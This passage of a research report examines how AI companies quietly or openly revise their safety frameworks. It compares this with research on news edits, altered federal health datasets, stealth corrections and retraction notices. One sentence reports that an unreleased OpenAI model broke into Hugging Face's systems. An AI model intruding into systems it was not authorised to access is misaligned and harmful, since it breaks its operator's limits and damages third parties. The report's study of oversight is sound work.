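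OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 left a similar gap. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. He wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," though Goldman and Kahn reported that he was happy with the update overall.

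A footnote in OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework contains a new rule for fine-tuned models. If OpenAI has already found that a model falls below its "High" danger threshold, fine-tuned versions will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. None of the twelve items in the framework's change log mentions this rule, though OpenAI called them "key changes" and did not claim that the list was complete. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the list as a changelog. Mowshowitz also objected to another change missing from it, the removal of the explicit mention of "unknown unknowns", or dangers that nobody has yet identified.

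### Retreats that companies announced

In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk, a controversial change that it disclosed prominently. This meant it would no longer test new models before release for their ability to manipulate people. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. It would instead rely on usage rules and on monitoring how people used its models.

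Because OpenAI had announced the change, experts could debate it immediately. Oren Etzioni, the former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher thought usage rules were a reasonable approach, since persuasion is hard to test before release. Other parts of the revision strengthened the framework, and Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed dropping persuasion, approved of the tougher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

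In February 2025, Google posted a new version of its AI principles that left out its earlier promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune reported the change the next day in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

Anthropic made the most significant open reduction in safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic explained its reasons in a post the same day.

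Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, but these depend on its competitors. It will delay as needed if it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched those measures. If neither condition holds, it may still pause, but the policy does not require it to.

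Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if the pressure was real, holding a company to a strict promise could make the test results in its system cards less trustworthy.

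Chris Painter, a director at the AI evaluation group METR, welcomed the new policy's emphasis on transparent risk reports. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, he also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a more flexible policy allows safety to slip gradually. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had published four more versions of the policy and twice revised its threshold for automated AI research. It had previously promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that it is growing and that some of the information is highly sensitive.

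Some of the other revisions added oversight, such as giving the trust that helps hold Anthropic accountable a say over outside reviewers. A reader would need to compare all the versions to judge whether Painter's worry was justified, because each explanation covers only one revision.

Old versions also let readers check whether a company keeps its promises on time. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the "Critical" danger level. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. By then it had determined that Astra might have reached that level in hacking ability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training and research.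 Anyone with the 2025 text could see that the update was late or nearly late.

Leading AI companies now often weaken their safety commitments openly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. Some of the companies had made their pledges conditional on competitors' actions. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

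The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades partly reflect those views. A sceptic can check the finding about pledges more easily than the grades, at least for companies whose old and new texts are both available.

Anthropic received the index's highest overall grade, a C+, and a B+ for sharing information, but the index also urged it to reverse its retreat on pausing. A company can be more open than its rivals about its safety policy while weakening that policy. A public version history makes such a change harder to hide, but it cannot stop a company that is willing to announce the change and accept the criticism.

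### Rules that companies bypass without editing them

The Midas Project also tracks cases in which a company does not change its rules but, in the group's view, fails to follow them. Gallagher describes a framework that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published in August 2025. It barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. A version history of the framework would not reveal this kind of case, because the text had not changed.

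OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for hacking ability, and the Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. In the introduction to the safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule was meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Mowshowitz and Adler both concluded that the wording was clear. An archive that establishes the rule's exact wording would not settle this disagreement about its meaning.

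Dates were more helpful in a case involving Google. On 12 February 2026 the company released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document similar to a system card. Gallagher took this to suggest that users had spent seven days using an unannounced model while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation. The dated records show the week between the two releases but cannot prove that the upgrade used the new model.

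A company can also put its promises in a new document. Shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says that it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Anthropic replies, in effect, that the compliance framework is meant to meet legal requirements, while the voluntary policy sets out what the company considers best practice. Someone following the history of the older policy would not see the new document appear. Outsiders therefore need a dated list of all the company's safety documents as well as the versions of each.

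### No known rate of unannounced edits

Nobody appears to have published a systematic estimate of how often AI companies edit safety documents without announcing it. The known cases are a poor basis for one because journalists and watchdogs pay most attention to famous companies and major launches. The Internet Archive happened to save at least six copies of the Astra post in one afternoon. A smaller developer could change a system card between two snapshots taken months apart, and no outsider would have the version in between.

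Automated trackers can monitor more pages, but people still have to judge the changes they find. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service, saved OpenAI's safety page on 19 August and 5 September 2026, with a hash for each version. Its summary reports that OpenAI removed links to several system cards and added a "Load more" button. The links may just have moved behind the button, and the service rated the change as low severity. A study that counted every change like this as a silent edit would find a high rate, but that rate would be little evidence about honesty. Relying on the tracker's severity ratings could instead cause the study to miss a one-word edit that removed a commitment.

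A study that compared saved versions with companies' announcements would therefore need people to classify each change without knowing which company made it. They would also have to search footnotes and linked files for announcements, because disclosures are easy to miss, as the article about Anthropic's dropped promise showed.

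## What studies of edited news articles and government data found

Studies have found that news sites change a large share of their online articles, mostly in minor ways. In a sample of US federal health datasets from early 2025, agencies disclosed only about one in eight of their substantial changes.

### How researchers detect and classify edits

A researcher outside the publisher has to find edits by fetching the same page repeatedly and keeping every version that differs from the last. NewsDiffs, an archive of edited news stories, does this with a program that extracts an article's plain text and stores it in Git, a system programmers use to track versions of code. Price and Sullivan said in their slide talk *NewsDiffs* (2013) that covering another news site took 30 to 40 lines of code and perhaps an hour. Computing power limited the archive more, because it ran on free university servers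 through Price's own account.

The next step is to line up the sentences of two versions. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes into additions, deletions, edits and refactors. An edit is a sentence that changed but still has a recognisable counterpart, and a refactor is one that was deliberately moved up or down the article. To decide whether two sentences match, a program finds the most similar word in one sentence for each word in the other, then averages the similarity scores. They count as a match if the average passes a threshold. The program compares them in one direction at a time because editors often merge sentences. A short sentence that has become half of a long one still scores highly, since all its words have a counterpart.

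Suppose a news site publishes a short story about a delivery robot that hit a cyclist, then revises it two hours later:

| First version | Revised version | Type of change | Probable reason label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no sentence) | The cyclist has a broken wrist. | Addition | Fact |
| The company ignored warnings about the brakes. | The company received warnings about the brakes. | Edit | Style (tone) |
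| Police have closed the steet. | Police have closed the street. | Edit | Style (spelling) |

If the program counted only exact word matches, the softened claim would score six out of seven, or 0.86, and the spelling fix four out of five, or 0.80. The spelling fix would then count as the bigger change, even though softening the claim withdraws an accusation against the company. Spangher and colleagues got their best results with a measure that gives partial credit to words with similar meanings, but it doesn't measure importance either.

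They tested the matching on articles in which two experts had paired the sentences by hand. It scored 89.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false matches and missed ones. The successor project traced many of the errors to software that split the text into sentences badly, and fixing this raised the score to 95.

Working out why someone made an edit is harder. For *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), Spangher, Huang and colleagues worked with two journalists and a copy editor to define 20 categories of edits, grouped under fact, style, narrative and other. Eleven annotators with professional editing experience labelled about 9,200 pairs of sentences. The researchers then trained a language model on those labels and used it to classify the edits in the full collection. The best models scored about 75 overall, but the highest score on factual edits was only about 59.

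The scheme has no separate label for a weakened accusation or promise, such as a change from "will" to "should" in a safety framework. A human annotator might call this a correction or a change of emphasis. The model would probably label it a "tonal edit", a change that reflects a writer's personal or artistic preference, because it gave that label to many edits from rarer categories. It gave the label to more than half of the rewritten sentences that it classified as fact, style or narrative.

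### How often news articles change

By March 2013, NewsDiffs was tracking about 28,000 New York Times articles. Editors had changed 44 percent of them at least once and 15 percent at least three times. The share that changed was 20 to 30 percent in the opinion, books and fashion sections and 55 to 60 percent in sports, world and New York regional news. Nine percent of the articles had an official correction.

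The 44 percent includes every new quotation, changed byline and moved comma, and Price and Sullivan did not report how many of the changes were substantive. Subtracting 9 from 44 therefore does not show that the Times had hidden errors in 35 percent of its articles. Readers who looked only for correction notices would still miss most revised articles, since at most about one in five had a notice.

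*The Times, They Are A-Changin'*, by Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues, covered a broader mix of US publishers, of varying popularity and political leanings. The researchers collected more than 600,000 articles over nine months and found that 165,000 of them, about 27 percent, changed after publication. Using language-processing software, they estimated that 22 percent of the changes altered the meaning of the paragraph. Many such changes are legitimate, such as updating a death toll that was correct when the reporter wrote it.

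The NewsEdits collection is larger, with 1.2 million articles and 4.6 million versions from 22 outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada between 2006 and 2021. About 45 percent of the articles come from the BBC and the Guardian. Fox articles have about 1.5 versions each, compared with 4.5 for The New York Times and 9 for the Toronto Star, though some of this difference may come from how the tools captured each site.

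Across the collection, 17.6 percent of sentences were edited, 6.8 percent added, 3.6 percent deleted and 1.1 percent refactored. These percentages are less certain than they look because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its main text gives 10.2 million added sentences, while a comparison table in its appendix gives 21.7 million. The paper also says headlines changed in 17 percent of version pairs, but its count of 376,944 in a sample of 2 million pairs is nearly 19 percent. *The MediaSpin Dataset* (2024), which uses a language model to label bias in edited headlines, repeats both the count and the percentage.

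Factual changes are a minority in every available estimate. *NewsEdits 2.0* labels about 18 percent of classified changes as factual, 24 percent as stylistic and 58 percent as narrative, which is mostly background information. Factual changes make up 30 percent of sentence additions, but 9 percent of rewrites and 6 percent of deletions. The paper's breakdown by news section gives much lower shares, from 1.6 percent in business to 5.9 percent in politics, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 2022 paper used event-detection software, and its results imply that about one in six edited sentences described a different event from the earlier version.

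These findings do not give a rate of errors. The model in *NewsEdits 2.0* classified about 2.7 million changes as fact, style or narrative edits, and labelled only 48 of them as corrections. But it was poor at recognising rare categories, and a correction can look the same as an update with new information. If a death toll rises from 23 to 50, the reporter may have made a mistake or more people may have died, and the old and new sentences alone do not show which.

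In 2022, Spangher and colleagues also searched the sentences that editors had added to articles and found 14,301 correction notices. Their search terms included "version" and "article", so the count could include sentences that were not corrections. They did not check which factual changes lacked a notice, which would be needed to estimate how many errors newsrooms fix silently.

An archive could use software that predicts edits to schedule extra visits to unstable pages, but it would miss many important edits if it relied on the predictions to choose which pages to save. Experienced journalists scored 80.1 when they guessed whether an article would have another version. The best model scored 77.6 when it was told how many versions the article already had. Without this information, no model scored above 66. Predicting which facts would change was much harder. In the 2024 study, a former journalist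 scored 41.2, the best trained model 25.4 and OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-4 15.4. The trained model was more reliable on the sentences it rated most likely to change, where about 74 percent of its predictions were correct.

### Which changes newsrooms disclose

The correction notices that Spangher and colleagues quote mostly concern errors that an editor can state in one sentence. One story misattributed comments to a NATO spokesman, another misreported a car's speed, and a third called spires gargoyles. A change of emphasis, like the one in the Times editorial on the Obama administration, is harder to describe in such a notice.

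In October 2011, the Times reported that New York police had arrested dozens of Occupy Wall Street demonstrators "after allowing them onto the bridge". Within 20 minutes, according to The Signal, the paper had rewritten the opening paragraph without those words, a change that appeared to shift blame from the police to the protesters. The reporter defended the edit by saying that the body of the article had stayed consistent. Price and Sullivan write that this was hard to judge without the old version, which apparently survived only because somebody had left a browser tab open.

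The BBC took three years to disclose problems with a 2004 science story about N'kisi, a supposedly telepathic parrot. In 2006 it removed the word "telepathy" without a correction, and in May 2007 it replaced the whole article. Three months later it added a note saying that the original had contained errors it could not correct, with a link to a copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The note was good, but readers of the edited page in 2006 had no sign that the BBC had withdrawn the story's most striking claim.

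Jill Abramson, then the incoming executive editor of the Times, told the paper's public editor that it was "unrealistic" to preserve a permanent record of everything it had published. Price and Sullivan replied that Wikipedia already did so, and that NewsDiffs had shown that even outsiders could do it. According to their own list of goals, the NewsDiffs archive worked well as a reference for changes that people already knew about, but they still needed tools to sift through the edits and find new ones.

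### Unlogged changes to US health datasets

In July 2025, The Lancet published *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, by Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard. They compared the changes they found in government data with the changes the data's publisher had logged, which the news studies had not done.

Freilich and Kesselheim's sample was 232 health datasets that agencies had edited between late January and late March 2025, excluding any that they updated regularly (Galvin, 2025, *Trump officials 'secretly' changed US health data in 'gender ideology' crackdown*). The datasets covered subjects such as veterans' health care, stroke deaths and tobacco use. Federal agencies must keep public lists describing their datasets, and Freilich and Kesselheim compared the wording of current versions with earlier copies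 from the Internet Archive by hand, using Microsoft Word's comparison tool (The Journalist's Resource, *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*).

The researchers found substantial alterations in about 114 datasets, or 49 percent of the sample. Agencies had changed a classification or category, such as a column heading, in 89 of them and descriptive text in about 25. In 106, the agency had replaced "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets included a note about the change, leaving about 87 percent without one. Galvin adds that the fields meant for such notes were still empty in early May.

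Galvin describes a sample made up only of datasets that agencies had already edited, so the 49 percent is the share of those edits that were substantial, not a rate for federal data in general. Many other datasets had no archived copy to compare, so Freilich and Kesselheim acknowledge that their sample may not be representative. They compared only words, so the study can't show whether anyone changed the numbers.

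A changed label can still mislead an analyst. The Department of Veterans Affairs published a dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2022 and left it unchanged until March 2025, when it renamed the "gender" column "sex" and changed the title and description to match. People may answer a question about gender differently from one about sex, so if the original survey asked about gender, the new heading misdescribes the answers. However, in a quarter of the altered datasets the edit made the labels more consistent, because the agency had already used both words for the same data.

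A few changes went further than this substitution. In four datasets, agencies replaced "social determinants of health" with "non medical factors". In another, a question about whether clinical trials for post-traumatic stress disorder were "gender diverse" became one about whether they included men and women.

The edits followed an executive order of 20 January that told agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". Agencies made 4 percent of the edits in late January and 72 percent in March. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that agencies were complying with the order, which is plausible given the wording and timing, but the agencies had not confirmed or explained the changes when Galvin reported on them. A one-line log entry would have shown why the changes were made. According to PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms*, the researchers want agencies to track every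 version so that the public can see what changed, when and why.

Counting lost data is even harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* traces the widely repeated figure of 3,000 removed datasets to a counter on data.gov, the government's central catalogue. That counter is an unreliable measure of losses. The catalogue grew by 6,000 entries in one month of 2025 and shrank by 2,000 the next, and such swings are normal when agencies reorganise their websites. The tracker described in the article counts only whole data products that agencies have stopped producing, and requires primary evidence for each. By July 2026 it listed 28. It separately records that hundreds of continuing datasets have lost variables.

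The tracker's staff also try to exclude ordinary turnover. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped publishing economic output for metropolitan areas, it explained that publishing the figures had forced it to withhold more county data for privacy reasons. It also released a tool that lets users make their own estimates. The staff do not count this as a loss. When the Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, the staff could not work out how it had reclassified the data because nobody had archived the earlier report.

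### How far these findings apply to AI safety documents

The news figures are a poor guide to how often system cards change. Readers expect a breaking story to develop, and the median time between versions is under two hours at the Associated Press, The New York Times and The Washington Post. But researchers cite a system card as a fixed report of finished tests. In *NewsEdits 2.0*, statistics appeared in 28 percent of sentences whose facts later changed and only 8 percent of the others. This is partly because figures such as casualty counts grow as events unfold, while scores in a system card have no such reason to grow.

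Incident records are more like news articles, since investigations and lawsuits continue after the first report. An incident database with many revisions may simply have diligent editors. A high revision rate would be more surprising for system cards.

The federal datasets are a better comparison for system cards. Agencies had published many of them as finished work, analysts relied on them, and the agencies could relabel old results when their policy changed. But nearly all the alterations made the same substitution, probably in response to one order, so the study recorded a burst of edits and doesn't show how often agencies normally edit datasets. An AI company could produce a similar burst by renaming a risk category in all its old system cards. A study of such edits should therefore report how many separate decisions led to them as well as how many documents changed.

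Some of the difficulties in these studies also apply to AI documents. Most edits are harmless, and there are so many that the few that matter are hard to find. Outside archives are also incomplete. The NewsEdits team tried to add news from outside the Western world but got no replies from the activists who collected it, and the study of health data had to leave out datasets without an archived copy. AI documents from developers outside the English-speaking world could have the same problem. Edits could be missed even at a famous company. OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its Astra launch post and then restored it, and a program that visited the page once a day could have missed the change.

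A system card can also become misleading without being edited. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change to an AI system already in use that materially affects what users experience, without a public disclosure tying it to a named version and date. For example, a company might replace the filter that blocks dangerous requests but leave the model alone. If the system card still described the old filter, an archive would show an unchanged document, and readers could wrongly conclude that the safeguards hadn't changed either.

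## What retraction notices reveal and leave out

Scientific journals have a stricter rule for revisions than news sites do. When a published paper turns out to be wrong, the journal should leave it online and attach a notice explaining the problem. Journals have done this for decades, so researchers have been able to study how much the notices explain, how often journals skip them and whether later authors see them.

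### Corrections, expressions of concern, retractions and removals

A journal publishes a correction when an error, such as a mislabelled figure, doesn't change a paper's conclusions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends publishing a notice that details the changes and posting a new version of the paper rather than overwriting the old one, according to EditFast's *Corrections, retractions, and expressions of concern*. If an editor has credible doubts but not enough evidence to settle them, the journal can publish an expression of concern. A journal retracts a paper when readers can no longer rely on its findings, whether because of an honest mistake or fraud, but the paper stays available to read. In a removal, which is rare, the journal also takes down the text.

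The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for journals and publishers, advises editors on which kind of notice to publish. Its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) told journals to state who was retracting an article and why, and to make the notice free to read. COPE published a third version in September 2025. Its new grounds for retraction include unverifiable authorship and undisclosed involvement of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE advises editors who are confident that an article is unreliable not to wait for the author's university to finish investigating. If editors need several months to resolve a credible concern, COPE advises them to publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

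COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". The guidelines' web page has its own dated change history, with entries as small as "Case edits" on 13 December 2019.

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), covers how publishers should communicate a retraction. A publisher should put "RETRACTED:" before the article's title, with the colon to distinguish the label from a title that begins with the word "Retracted". It should watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page, and link the article and the notice to each other. It should also notify the databases and archives that received the article, and make reasonable efforts to tell repositories that hold the data. If the publisher has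 to remove the text, for example because of a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, it should leave a tombstone page with the title, the authors and the reason.

All of this is voluntary, and NISO left ordinary corrections out of its scope. Most edits to incident records and system cards are more like corrections than retractions.

### Notices that leave out the reason

A journal can clearly label a paper as retracted and still give readers the wrong idea of what happened. In *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012) examined all 2,047 articles that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, listed as retracted on 3 May 2012. They read the retraction notices, then looked for other accounts of the same cases, including news coverage and reports from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct allegations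 in federally sponsored research.

Accounts other than the retraction notices led researchers to change the recorded cause for 158 articles, or about 8 percent. They also reclassified 118 of the 742 retractions in an earlier study from error to fraud. One notice mentioned only "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis", but a Harvard investigation of the same article had found "many instances of data fabrication and falsification". For 119 articles, the journal had given no reason for the retraction.

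In the final count, misconduct accounted for 67 percent of retractions and error for 21 percent. Fraud or suspected fraud accounted for 43 percent of all retractions, and duplicate publication and plagiarism made up the rest of the misconduct. Earlier studies had put the share due to error 1.5 to 3 times higher, according to Scientific American.

The method could expose a misleading notice only if someone else had published a fuller account. Notices about research without US federal money would have been easier to miss, so 158 is probably an undercount. The headline figures also depend on how researchers classify the cases. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (Grieneisen and Zhang, 2012) covered many more disciplines and attributed only 20 percent of retractions to alleged research misconduct. It attributed 43 percent to a loss of faith in the data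 or their interpretation, a category that could include both mistakes and unproven fraud.

Recent work still finds retractions with no identifiable reason. In *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* (2025), the researchers could not identify why journals had retracted 28 of the 181 papers. *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026) found misconduct in about three-quarters of 381 cases. The median was three reasons per paper, so a form with room for only one would lose much of the explanation.

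Notices are vague partly because of who writes them and when. Fang and colleagues point out that authors often write the notices for their own retracted articles and may not want to implicate themselves in misconduct. Some refuse to take part in a correction at all, according to an article in Science Editor, a journal for journal editors. Journals also often retract an article before the results of an investigation are in. The Office of Research Integrity took more than 20 months on average to finish the 285 investigations it concluded between 2001 and 2010.

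The law also limits what journals can publish. Universities may share only some of what they learn in a misconduct investigation, and a journal may need a university's consent to mention its findings. This is why NISO classes the reason for a retraction as "recommended" rather than "essential". The author of the notice is also only "recommended", because a publisher can't always name one. A journal can therefore supply every essential field without saying why it retracted the paper or who decided on the wording.

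COPE asks journals to give a reason for a retraction, but it has limited power over those that don't. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some notices "just say this paper has been retracted".

Some of these omissions are reasonable. COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explains in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors judge whether a paper is credible, while institutions determine intent and blame. An editor may know that an image is a duplicate without knowing whether the duplication was deliberate. The same distinction would help editors of incident databases, who could state that the evidence no longer supports a claim without deciding whether the person who made it lied.

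NISO warns that people and software may take a missing tag to mean there was no such concern, when the publisher may not have been allowed to mention it. A required field with "withheld for legal reasons" as an option would remove that ambiguity.

### Papers that journals changed without a notice

René Aquarius, a researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure from a 2016 study of the blood-brain barrier and reported them on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers. A month later, the journal had replaced the figure without a note. It published a formal correction only after Aquarius complained, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024).

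This case led to a wider search. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines a stealth correction as a change to a published article with no correction note or other sign of it. The search found 131 articles with stealth corrections, published between 2005 and 2024. In 92 of them, the journal had changed content such as figures, data or text, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*. The other changes were to details such as authors' names, conflict of interest statements and publication dates.

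These cases don't give a rate, because the team collected them from PubPeer, social media and their own reading, and 76 of the 131 came from one journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*. Only eight of the 32 cases that Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) added in *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* were changes to content. The mix of changes depends heavily on which publishers someone happened to check.

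In 16 of the new cases, the publisher MDPI had moved articles out of a special issue edited by one of their authors. The Directory of Open Access Journals can delist a journal if such articles make up more than a quarter of a special issue, so the moves lowered a share that the directory uses to judge journals. MDPI replied that the scientific record had not changed and that it didn't owe readers a notice. The text of the articles stayed the same, but moving them changed a count, as merging duplicate entities does in the AI Incident Database.

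Elsevier, another large publisher, told Retraction Watch in 2024 that it did not correct articles without a formal notice. The 2026 update nevertheless includes three Elsevier articles in which somebody had silently replaced an image. Elsevier retracted all three, but only four to twelve months after readers spotted the swap. During that time, anyone who opened one of the articles saw a repaired image and no warning.

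*Academ-AI* (2024) documents similar edits to papers whose authors had left in "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. One journal deleted the phrase and added a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading. That statement was also gone less than two months after it was seen. Another journal disclosed that it had republished an article "with minor changes" but didn't say what they were.

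Tom Heyman, a statistician at Leiden University, has studied the corrections that psychology journals announce. Heyman told Retraction Watch that journals often describe these corrections as minor, whereas the silent changes to content that Aquarius's team found tended to be consequential. An announced correction can also mislead if the publisher plays down its effect on the conclusions.

Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, thinks it was fine for a journal to add a missing middle initial to one of her papers without a notice. She would combine a complete version history with clear rules about which changes deserve readers' attention. Aquarius and colleagues want submission systems to log every change publicly. The proposals are compatible, since a journal could record the middle initial in the history without sending anyone an alert.

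### Notices that later authors miss or ignore

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied how papers are cited after a journal publishes a retraction notice. They searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. To allow for publication delays, they counted a citation as coming after a retraction only if it appeared in a later calendar year. They found 13,252 sentences that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4 percent) acknowledged the retraction.

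Scientists who cite a retracted paper may know about the retraction. Fang and colleagues describe a 2005 Science paper that other scientists kept citing after its retraction because it was the first to identify the protein visfatin as a hormone-like signal from fat tissue. The journal had retracted it over a different claim, about the protein's insulin-like effects, and had marked both the web page and the PDF. But Fang and colleagues also found a retracted Nature article whose PDF had no mark. Someone who had saved that file, or received it from a colleague, could easily have missed the retraction.

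Retraction seems to reduce citations overall. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study that compared citations to 250 retracted articles over equal periods before and after retraction and found a drop for 240 of them. However, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) reports that 238 of 792 cited articles received more citations after retraction than before. Timing could partly explain this, since a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

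Authors who cite a retracted paper are much more likely to mention the retraction if it is famous. The Lancet partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism in 2004, and retracted it fully in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 38 percent of the works that cited it between 2005 and 2010 documented the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 72 percent documented either the partial or the full retraction. Few mistaken entries in an incident database will get that much publicity, so the database's editors can't count on the news to spread a correction.

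Information from a retracted paper can also spread through work that doesn't cite it. In another study that Hsiao and Schneider review, researchers looked at 35 articles that described the methods or results of one retracted paper. They found 161 later citations of those articles, 23 of which relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Software that checks reference lists for retracted papers would have missed those 23 cases.

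### What shared retraction data has changed

Until 2023, software for flagging retracted papers had to rely on incomplete data. Publishers register articles with Crossref, a non-profit that maintains permanent identifiers for them. They can register retractions there too, but many didn't. When Crossref (2023) bought Retraction Watch's database, it had about 14,000 retractions of its own, compared with 43,000 in the database. Allowing for overlap, the combined total was around 50,000, so publishers had registered little more than a quarter of the known retractions.

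Crossref made the Retraction Watch database public and agreed to pay Retraction Watch $120,000 a year, rising annually, to keep it up to date. Programs can now request every retraction in the combined data. Each entry includes the affected article's identifier, the type of update, the date and the source of the information.

Tools that use these data can still disagree. The reference manager Zotero has used the Retraction Watch database since 2019. In the Zotero forum thread *Retracted articles*, a user suspected that it was missing retractions recorded only in Crossref, and gave an example that both Crossref and the publisher had marked. Science Editor (2024) warns readers not to assume that a paper stands just because the data don't mark it as retracted.

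Publishers can fairly reply that matters have improved. Retraction data are now free and much more complete, and NISO has provided a common format. MDPI introduced a public "minor correction" category, and Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases of it silently moving articles between collections. In 2026 COPE brought back a code of conduct with mandatory standards for its members, although The Scholarly Kitchen quotes Ridgway saying that COPE "is not a regulator". Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many flawed papers, thinks the 2025 guidelines are too vague about timing, because journals can take months to publish a notice after deciding to retract.

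It is harder to tell whether readers behave differently. Hsiao and Schneider's citing articles come from a collection dated May 2019, long before Crossref bought the database. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, still put acknowledgement of retractions at about 5 percent, but was summarizing existing studies. The tools are clearly better, but a new citation study is needed to show whether authors now notice more retractions.

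### A change notice for AI records

Suppose an incident database lists a recording of a mayor as a deepfake. On 1 March the database publishes a snapshot with 120 deepfake incidents, including this one. A tracker downloads the snapshot and puts 120 on its chart. On 20 April a forensic laboratory shows that the recording is genuine, so the editors withdraw the entry.

The failures in journals suggest six things that the editors should publish:

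| Field | Entry for the mayor's recording | Problem in journals |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change | The database's editors, after a reader sent them the laboratory report | Some notices have no named author |
| What changed | Status changed from "incident" to "withdrawn"; version 3 remains readable | Journals replaced figures without saying so |
| Why | The recording is genuine, so no AI system was involved | Journals gave no reason for 119 of 2,047 retractions |
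| When | Withdrawn on 20 April; first published on 10 February | Readers need dates to work out which copies are wrong |
| Links in both directions | Version 3 links to the notice, and the notice links to version 3 | A saved PDF had no mark of retraction |
| Machine-readable signal | Incident number, "withdrawn", a code for the reason, and the date | Crossref lacked most known retractions |

The editors should have to give the reason by choosing one or more codes from a fixed list and adding a sentence of explanation. NISO sees benefits in a shared list of reasons for retraction but didn't require one, partly because that might discourage publishers from taking part. A single incident database could adopt a list more easily than thousands of journals could.

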